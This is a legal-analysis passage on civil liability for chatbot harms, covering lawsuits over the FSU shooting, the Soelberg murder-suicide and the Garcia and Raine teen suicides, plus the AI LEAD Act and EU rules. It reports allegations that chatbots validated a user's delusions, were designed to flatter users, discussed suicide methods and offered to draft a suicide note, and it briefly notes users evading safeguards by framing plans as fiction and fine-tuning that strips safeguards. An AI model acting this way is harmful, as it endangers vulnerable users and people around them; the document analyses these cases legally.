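A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360 reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known of the plan and denies any duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. At last report, the judge had not decided whether the case could proceed. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting.

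If OpenAI is right about what it knew, the widow could rely on *Tarasoff* only by showing that the company should have recognized the danger. She would do better to argue that ChatGPT should have refused to help the gunman, whether or not anyone at OpenAI was monitoring his messages. That argument would focus on the company's choices about how ChatGPT handles questions from someone planning an attack, rather than on what this one user wrote.

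The Soelberg lawsuits concern how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over the deaths, one by Adams's estate in California state court and one by Soelberg's estate in federal court. Both blame ChatGPT for feeding Soelberg's delusions. The federal complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that people had implanted computer chips in him and that his mother was trying to kill him. His estate argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users, which would have made it dangerous for anyone losing touch with reality. The reported allegations do not include a claim that OpenAI ignored a warning about Soelberg.

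OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case because of the one in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The ruling lets both suits continue and does not decide whether OpenAI owed Adams or Soelberg a duty. The state case is now grouped with about a dozen others against the company.

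Seeborg's distinction matters because a court might hold that OpenAI owes its users a duty not to worsen their delusions, yet refuse to extend that duty to the people around them. OpenAI could then owe the duty to Soelberg, its user, but not to Adams, the mother he killed. That would be an odd result, because Soelberg at least chose to use ChatGPT, while Adams had no say. But it would follow courts' usual reluctance to hold a company responsible for someone else's violence.

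### Foreseeing misuse when a model has countless uses

If a developer knows nothing specific about a user, a claimant has to argue that the developer should have foreseen the misuse anyway. This is harder with a general-purpose model because it has so many uses. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, considers the problem. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, issued this statement in July 2026. It covers harm that nobody used AI to cause deliberately, although it also discusses misuse by others. It does not bind any court, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

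*AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains the taskforce's doubts. The developer of a tool for reading medical scans can foresee that errors will hurt patients. The developer of a general-purpose model may find it much harder to foresee any particular use, so the taskforce thinks such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The taskforce compares a developer that knows people may misuse its model to a knife maker that knows some knives will be used in violent crime.

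English law can hold people responsible for what others do with a "source of danger" they created. The taskforce considers it "not impossible" that this would cover a developer that releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain kinds of harm. It expects such cases to be rare and thinks that the more general the system is, the more extreme the circumstances must be. A&O Shearman finds the knife comparison weaker than the taskforce suggests, because misuse of a powerful model could do far more damage than misuse of a knife. Its lawyers still expect few successful claims, because English judges are reluctant to recognize a duty to an unlimited class of people.

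The comparison with a knife maker also fails because OpenAI could read Van Rootselaar's conversations and close her account, whereas a knife maker never learns who bought the knife and cannot take it back. The comparison suits an open-weight release better, though a developer, unlike most knife makers, may discover new uses for its product after releasing it.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, goes in the opposite direction. The article concerns American negligence law and physical injuries from AI agents that work with little or no human supervision. American courts may consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause. Abungu would change the duty decision in states where it still depends largely on foreseeability. Judges there would accept that agents may foreseeably injure people through broad categories of failure, including misuse, without asking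 whether the developer could have foreseen the particular chain of events. Juries would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote.

Abungu's main justification is that developers choose to build systems they cannot predict. Engineers could use simpler methods whose reasoning people can follow, such as decision trees. They prefer large neural networks because these perform better, and they let the networks develop their own strategies. Abungu argues that it would be unfair for a company to gain from that choice and then escape liability because the results surprised it. Abungu accepts that unpredictability is partly inherent in complex systems but thinks more careful design could still reduce it. Following industry custom does not excuse developers either.

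This reasoning is more persuasive for accidents than for misuse. A shooter's intentions do not come from a neural network, and people could misuse a fully transparent chatbot too. But developers also choose to offer one model for almost every purpose, and a company that profits from that breadth has a weak case when it argues that the model has too many uses for anyone to foresee the dangerous ones. Breadth makes unusual crimes harder to predict, but not common ones, and people have long sought information to help them plan violence.

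The taskforce and Abungu would therefore probably disagree about a case like Tumbler Ridge. Under the taskforce's approach, the plaintiffs would need to show extreme circumstances to establish a duty. Abungu writes about agents, and ChatGPT was mostly answering messages, but if a judge extended Abungu's approach to chatbots, the plaintiffs could argue that using one to plan a shooting is a familiar kind of misuse. If OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", as the plaintiffs allege, that would be good evidence that the company had already foreseen this kind of misuse and built a detector for it.

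A&O Shearman notes a similar problem in English law, where a company that sends out safety updates may be more likely to owe a duty of care, which seems to punish caution. But the firm's lawyers say withholding updates is probably riskier, because someone is more likely to be harmed and, if the company owes the duty anyway, the missing updates could count as carelessness. Abungu's proposal gives developers a similar reason to prepare. If the duty is settled in advance, a developer gains nothing by avoiding evidence of how people might misuse its model. Records showing that it tested for violent planning before release and fixed what it found would help it a great deal, because the jury will decide whether those steps were enough.

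## Garcia and Raine: product liability and the defense of user misuse

Product liability lets an injured person focus on what the developer sold rather than on how carefully the developer behaved, as in a negligence case. Parents whose children killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots have relied heavily on product liability. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk with invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In both cases the person who died was the user, so neither involves a user who meant to hurt someone else. But OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, and a developer would make the same argument about a user who stole from or poisoned someone with a chatbot's help.

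### What counts as a defect

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's design, like the soda bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling* (1944). Justice Roger Traynor argued in that case that customers should not have to prove that the maker was careless, because they can hardly know how the factory works. Manufacturing defects rarely matter for chatbots, since every customer uses the same model.

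A design defect affects every unit. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the design's dangers against its benefits. California uses both tests, and its version of the risk-utility test favors claimants. According to the standard jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the claimant must prove only that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The company then loses unless it proves that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and the cost and other disadvantages of that design.

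A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew of or could have discovered, even if the product's design is sound. Ramakrishnan notes that this duty and the risk-utility test are close to negligence in substance.

### Product or service

These rules apply only to products. Someone hurt by a service, such as a medical examination, generally has to prove negligence. For the Raines, the classification would decide whether they must prove that OpenAI was careless or whether OpenAI must prove that ChatGPT's design was worth its risks. It would also affect what evidence jurors hear. In California, a claimant cannot use a company's later repairs to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. This difference matters for software because companies change it often.

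American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated certain design features of social media platforms as products. The same year, a state judge in Los Angeles held that the platforms were not products, but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. The European Union has settled the question with a new directive that covers software.

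### Garcia: the app and the words

Character Technologies tried to have Garcia's lawsuit dismissed. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, a 2026 slide presentation, quotes its argument that the app was a service and product liability covers neither services nor "intangible content and ideas". Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case go forward on May 21, 2025, the date reported in ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

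Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. But Garcia also complained about features of the app, such as its failure to check users' ages. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from the app rather than from the ideas expressed in it.

Courts had drawn a similar line for books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide, and a federal appeals court held that the guide's contents were not a product. Features such as checking ages, remembering past conversations and flattering the user work in much the same way whatever the subject. But a chatbot that explains how to break into a warehouse has supplied information, as the mushroom guide did. The warehouse owner would probably have to argue that the defect was the lack of a safeguard, and the developer would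 reply that a safeguard is only a rule about what the chatbot may say.

The company's other main defense was free speech. It compared Garcia's case to lawsuits over music, films and video games that courts had dismissed, and argued that a damages award would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented Garcia, notes that Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts about whether the First Amendment protects what an algorithm produces without human involvement. The group overstates the ruling when it summarizes it as a finding that the outputs are not protected speech. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) more accurately says that the judge declined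 to classify the output. Another court could still decide that a chatbot's answers are speech, which would give plaintiffs more reason to rely on features such as age checks.

No higher court will review the ruling, because in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and four related ones in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

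### Raine: the alleged defects

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) includes design-defect and failure-to-warn claims under both strict liability and negligence, so the family could still go to trial on the negligence claims if a judge decided that ChatGPT was a service rather than a product. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son and, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts, offered to help draft his suicide note.

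Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs petitioned to group the Raine case with their own. In the petition, which San Francisco Superior Court published with *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they attributed users' psychological dependency to deliberate design choices. They alleged that ChatGPT stored intimate details in a lasting memory, imitated human empathy, agreed too readily with users' feelings and pushed for longer conversations. Nearly all of these alleged defects are features of the app rather than particular statements, which fits the distinction Conway drew.

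The Raines also addressed whether a safer design was feasible. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it lacked the means to stop these conversations. It could still argue that ending them would abandon people who had nobody else to talk to. Jurors would weigh that concern against the danger of letting the conversations continue.

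OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he said he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also said it had thoroughly tested GPT-4o, the model he used, including for its effects on users' mental health.

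### The misuse defense

OpenAI also said that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and its rules forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Malik, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, reports that the company also cited limits on its liability.

The terms are unlikely to defeat the case by themselves. Under Section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller's disclaimers do not bar an otherwise valid claim that a new product injured someone. Adam was also a minor, and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. The terms still have some value as evidence of warnings, but a rule about parental permission gives little protection if the company does not check that a parent has agreed.

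Misuse is a defense in California only under narrow conditions. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the misuse must count as the sole cause of the harm, and the company must prove that it was "so highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes because crashes are foreseeable, even though they are not an intended use of a car.

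By that standard, OpenAI's defense looks weak, partly because of its other arguments. OpenAI says it tested its model for effects on mental health and that its chatbot urged the user to seek help more than 100 times, so it evidently expected some users to be in distress. Teenage use was not extraordinary either. The lawyers' petition cites a Pew Research Center finding that the share of American teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork had doubled since 2023. OpenAI has a stronger argument about users who get around safeguards, for example by presenting a real plan as fiction. But people have used such tricks for as long as chatbots have refused requests, and a developer that tests its model before release will try them too.

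Even if OpenAI lost the misuse defense, the family would still have to prove that the design was a substantial factor in Adam's death. OpenAI could also ask the jury to reduce the damages for Adam's share of the fault, although jurors would compare him with other 16-year-olds rather than with a careful adult.

Evidence of causation may be unclear when a child was already ill. Ramakrishnan expects courts to help plaintiffs who have strong evidence of carelessness, as they have in other fields. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular accident, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. A plaintiff who proved that OpenAI skipped a test for suicidal users could make a similar argument.

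The same rule on misuse would apply if a user planned a crime, but the victim would find the claim harder to prove. A kitchen knife is not defective just because someone can foreseeably stab a person with it. The victim would have to identify a safer design that kept most of the product's usefulness, such as one that refuses a certain type of request, and show that it would probably have prevented the crime. As in a negligence claim, prevention is hard to show if the criminal had other sources of help.

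### Where the cases stand

On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI. The company supported the grouping, while the Raines and the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, opposed it. The judge also paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints' legal adequacy, until a single judge could take them over. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the number of suits had grown to about two dozen by July, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

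Some of the plaintiffs are alive and suing over psychological harm, for which it may be harder to recover damages. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes how a federal court in New York dismissed gambling addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings, holding that New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. California judges need not agree, but a suicide case avoids this problem because it involves a physical injury.

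States can sue without waiting for these cases, and on October 14, 2026, eight of them filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over its social media platforms.

The social media lawsuits are the nearest guide to what a jury might do. Thousands of them have been filed over harm to children's mental health, and in August 2026 lawyers were arguing about whether to combine the second and third test trials, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. The Los Angeles judge in these cases ruled that the platforms were not products, but the families still got to trial on negligence. The Raines' negligence claims may therefore matter as much as their product claims.

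### When a deployer changes the model

OpenAI both developed and deployed ChatGPT. When the developer and deployer are different companies, a claimant has to work out which one caused the defect. *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) is the leading California case on a similar question. Patrick O'Neil served on a Navy ship in the 1960s and died decades later of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued the makers of the ship's pumps and valves, although other companies had made the asbestos parts that harmed him. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating the harmful combination of the products.

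Similarly, a company that supplies a sound component is not responsible for the finished product unless it takes a substantial part in building the component into it. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's development and provided computing infrastructure that the app needed. According to Winston & Strawn, Conway applied the exception and concluded that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer if these allegations were true.

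Suppose a university fine-tunes a general-purpose model on old chats from its counseling service to create a friendly listener for students. The training makes the model less likely to refer people in crisis to a hotline, and a student dies. If the model was sound when the university received it and the university did the work alone, the component rule suggests that the university is responsible. If the developer's engineers helped prepare the training, the developer may also be responsible because it participated substantially in the work.

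A harder case is a model that loses its safeguards under almost any fine-tuning. The family could call that weakness a defect in the component itself, especially if the developer had advertised the model as suitable for fine-tuning. Before release, developers therefore have a reason to test whether their safeguards survive ordinary changes. The argument is much weaker against a developer whose customer removed the safeguards on purpose.

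### What product liability misses

Ramakrishnan doubts that product liability should be the main tool for governing AI, because it covers only products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed. It would not apply if an employee stole a carelessly stored model and used it to kill people, or if a developer used an unreleased model as its own sales agent and the model encouraged a stranger's delusions until the stranger attacked his brother. Releasing an open-weight model to promote another part of the business may count as commercial distribution, but a release with no commercial motive almost certainly does not. Negligence covers all these cases. Courts could extend product liability to them, but they would have to extend its other rules too. Every company in a chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a flawed open-weight model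 could end up paying along with the model's developer.

Even after an ordinary sale, focusing on the product's design can hide the developer's mistake. For example, its staff might ignore signs that a customer was preparing a cyberattack, even though the model worked as intended. Catherine Sharkey, a prominent advocate of product liability for AI, argues that jurors can treat choices about training data and testing as evidence of a defective design. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the framing still distorts how much those choices matter. In many states an injured person can add a negligence claim, but the same jurors decide both claims, and a confusing instruction on design may affect how they judge the company's conduct.

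The focus on customers is an even bigger problem when the user means harm. A thief who asks for a program to open warehouse doors, and gets one, has received what he expected. In the fertilizer case from the first section, the court dismissed the claim partly because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Customers' interests can also conflict with everyone else's. For example, further training that stops people from using a model to start a pandemic will probably make it less useful to honest biologists, and jurors who consider only what customers want would undervalue that precaution.

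Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for extreme behavior, such as confirming a user's obviously psychotic beliefs. But he would prefer to change negligence law so that jurors could infer the developer's carelessness from a model's behavior alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned. This would help the Raines more than the warehouse owner, because a model that writes a working program for a thief has not clearly malfunctioned.

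### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would settle several of these questions. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable, however careful it had been, for a product that was unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". That wording would leave OpenAI little room to rely on Adam Raine's breach of its terms, and another section would void terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

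The bill defines design to include testing, training data and unexpected skills, which answers part of Ramakrishnan's objection about hidden mistakes. Like his proposal, it lets jurors infer a defect from an incident of a type that defects ordinarily cause. It also counts financial losses as harm, so the warehouse owner could claim for a week's lost business as well as spoiled stock. But a claimant alleging a defective design would have to show that the flaw existed "at the time of sale or distribution", so it is unclear whether the bill would cover stolen and unreleased models.

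The bill defines "deployer" broadly enough to include anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. A deployer is liable as if it were the developer when it substantially modifies the system or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. The thief would therefore count as a deployer who had misused the coding assistant. The developer could also be liable if the misuse was foreseeable and the assistant was defective.

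The university would probably avoid liability more easily. A change is a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it, and a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service has both authorized and anticipated its customers' changes. The university could then ask the court to dismiss it from the case, as long as the developer was also a defendant and could pay. The family might reply that the university had designed a new AI system and was itself a developer. If that argument failed, the developer would pay for a mistake that the component rule would probably assign to the university. This outcome would encourage developers to check what their customers do with fine-tuning but give customers little reason to be careful.

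A deployer would be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Companies would then have a reason to avoid models from developers that could not pay for the harm they caused, and from foreign developers that American courts could not reach. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises a different concern, that the bill would apply to harm done before it passed if the lawsuit came afterward. That may be unfair to developers, who cannot go back and improve a model they have already released.

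According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill has been in the Senate Judiciary Committee since the day it was introduced. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Illinois legislators have introduced a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), that would divide responsibility between developers and deployers in a similar way.

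## The European Union's rules for model providers and the companies that build on them

The AI LEAD Act would rely on the threat of damages to make developers careful, while the European Union uses two laws. Under the AI Act, whose rules have applied in stages since 2025, developers and other companies have duties before anyone is hurt, and regulators can fine companies that neglect those duties. Under a new Product Liability Directive, injured people can claim compensation.

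Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model over the internet. A software company uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys the tool. A swindler with an ordinary account uses the same model to write hundreds of fake job offers, each asking the applicant to pay €500 for training. The tool might rank a woman last because she spent three years looking after her children, and she might then pay the swindler €500 for a job that does not exist.

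### Duties at each step

In the AI Act, a "deployer" is an organization that uses an AI system in its work, here the supermarket. The software company is the "provider" of an AI system, though American lawyers would call it the deployer. The developer is the provider of a model. Hiring tools count as high-risk systems, which have stricter rules.

| Party | Main duties under the AI Act | Starting date |
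|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | August 2, 2025 |
| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | The same, and also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | August 2, 2025 |
| Software company that makes the hiring tool | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible | December 2, 2027 |
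| Supermarket that uses the tool | Follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee the tool, tell applicants about it | December 2, 2027 |

The EU's AI Act contains little about users who commit fraud, since national criminal law already forbids it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for hiring tools by 16 months because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The rules on high-risk systems will not protect the woman whom the tool ranked last until December 2027. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect only in 2028.

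### What the developer must tell the software company

*Article 53* of the Act requires the developer to give companies that plan to build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, though the developer may protect its trade secrets. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, such as the model's license, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer must also record how it tested the model and the results, but it must give those records only to regulators who ask for them. So the software company could learn how long an application the model can read, but not whether anyone tested how the model treats applicants who took time off to raise children.

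Under Article 25, the software company should eventually get more from the developer. From December 2027, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to meet its own duties. A small company has little bargaining power over a developer the size of OpenAI or Google, but the 2026 amendments add a fine for breaking this rule, so the developer also has a reason to offer a decent agreement.

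### When a customer takes over the provider's duties

The supermarket might skip the hiring tool, paste the applications into an ordinary chatbot and ask for a ranking. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, with all the duties in the table's third row. So does a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one.

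The chatbot's original developer then stops being the provider of that particular system, but the 2026 amendments require it to help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the developer has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and most developers will presumably say so in their terms. The supermarket would then have to prove the safety of a system it cannot examine, so it would be more sensible to buy a proper hiring tool. The supermarket could argue that the developer, as the supplier of the system, still owes it a written agreement, because the rule requiring one has no such exception.

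If the software company changes the model itself, it may become the provider of a new general-purpose model, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this happens only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the company would have to use more than 10²⁵ for its own training. If the company does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. Fine-tuning on a few thousand old job applications takes far less computing than this. A company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes.

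The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Removing safeguards takes so little training that a business that did this for criminals would not count as a model provider. The original developer therefore has to plan for such changes in its own risk assessment.

### What developers must test before release

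Developers have the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risks that arise from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely enough to harm public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a copy of this part of the Act, Article 55 requires developers to test such models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce risks that stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the models, which includes what other people do with them after release.

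The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documentation that developers owe regulators and companies building on their models. The safety and security chapter deals with misuse, and every developer that follows it must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model.

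For a model that might write break-in programs, the developer works out how criminals could use it and decides how much risk is acceptable. Its testers must try about as hard to draw out dangerous skills as real attackers would. In most cases outside evaluators also test the model. They should get a version with as few safeguards as possible, because testers who are refused learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. The developer compares the results with its limits, allowing a margin for error, and must not release the model if the risk is too high. It can lower the risk by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests or giving access to trusted users first. It also sends a report with its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules.

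The swindler's job offers do not fit this process well. Fraud is not among the four risks, and manipulation in the Code means influencing large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so the risk of a model running scams on thousands of people at once might qualify. But a developer could probably follow the Code without checking whether its model writes fake job offers. Giving priority to tests for weapons and cyberattacks makes sense, since a single failure there could do enormous damage, but it leaves common crimes to the developer's own policies and whatever liability it faces.

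Developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but the 2026 regulation confirms that signing it does not create a presumption of conformity. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

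The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, but they can seek them under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It applies to products that first reach the market after December 8, 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

The directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and a general-purpose model inside someone else's tool counts as a component. If the model makes the tool defective, the injured person can sue the developer, the software company or both, and either can be made to pay the full amount. That company can then try to recover money from the other. A developer can escape liability if the defect came from the tool's design or from the software company's instructions. Terms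 of service cannot limit what either company owes the injured person.

The directive does not cover mere information, so developers will have an argument much like the one in *Garcia*. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a case under the old directive, a newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a severe skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. For the same reason, a bereaved family would have to base its claim on a chatbot's design rather than its words.

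### Foreseeable use and other people's crimes

In the earlier example, a man asks a chatbot how to hide a fatal amount of a painkiller in a relative's tea. If it answers and the relative dies, the family must first show that the chatbot was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". That person need not be the customer, so the relative's expectations also count. This avoids the main weakness of the American consumer-expectations test.

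Courts must also consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of attention or the behavior of children. Deliberate poisoning seems unlike either example. The AI LEAD Act would expressly cover foreseeable misuse, and the AI Act's new ban on systems that lack safeguards against making sexual images of real people without their consent expressly covers it too. Since judges must consider all the circumstances, the family could still argue that any chatbot developer knows some users will ask for help with a killing.

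If the family proves a defect, the developer can't reduce its share by pointing to the poisoner, because under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability does not shrink when a third party's act also caused the damage. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw in a product. American juries often divide the damages, but under the directive the developer pays the full amount and may be unable to recover any of it from the criminal.

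This rule makes it much less useful to argue that the user was mostly to blame, but the family must still prove that the defect helped cause the death.

### Easier proof

European claimants often have trouble getting a company's internal records, because many countries don't require the broad exchange of documents found in American lawsuits. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The order is useful only if records exist, which the AI Act makes more likely by requiring developers to document their testing.

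The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal role, the court can presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Courts have yet to decide whether Article 55 is such a safety rule. A family could argue that it exists to prevent injuries from misuse, while a developer would reply that it concerns dangers to society as a whole. If the family is right, a developer that skipped the required testing would have to rebut a presumption that its model was defective.

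A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a developer gains nothing by not looking for defects, as it could under a duty to warn. The developer of a hosted model also remains responsible for safety updates it should have supplied after release.

### Models that anyone can download

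Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from writing documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on how to use it, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* adds that the Act still covers open-source AI systems that are high-risk or fall under its transparency rules or prohibitions.

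Article 25 requires a written agreement between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Suppliers that publish other free components are exempt, but developers of open-weight general-purpose models are not, even for models without systemic risk. It is hard to see how this rule would work when the developer has never heard of the software company that downloaded its model.

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, however dangerous the software is. A student who posts a model as a hobby is exempt, while a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service probably is not. If a software company builds its tool on the student's model, it must pay for injuries the model causes and cannot recover the cost from the student.

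Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes its manufacturer. The test for a substantial change is risk rather than computing power, so a business that removes a model's safeguards could be liable as a manufacturer even though it falls far below the Commission's computing threshold. But unless other safety rules set a different test, a change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. A business that removed the safeguards might argue that the developer had foreseen their removal. Judges should reject this argument, because accepting it would penalize developers for anticipating such changes.

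### The national laws and the withdrawn directive

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt national laws that put the directive into effect, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. These laws may not be stricter or looser than the directive except where it allows. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The country's judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the loss.

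Many people would have no claim even if national law implemented the directive perfectly. The directive covers only death, injury to body or mind, damage to private property and loss of private data. The woman who paid for a fake job lost money, and she lost a chance at work because of the hiring tool. The owner of the robbed cold-storage warehouse has no claim because the thawed stock was business property. They must all rely on other national rules, most of which require proof of fault.

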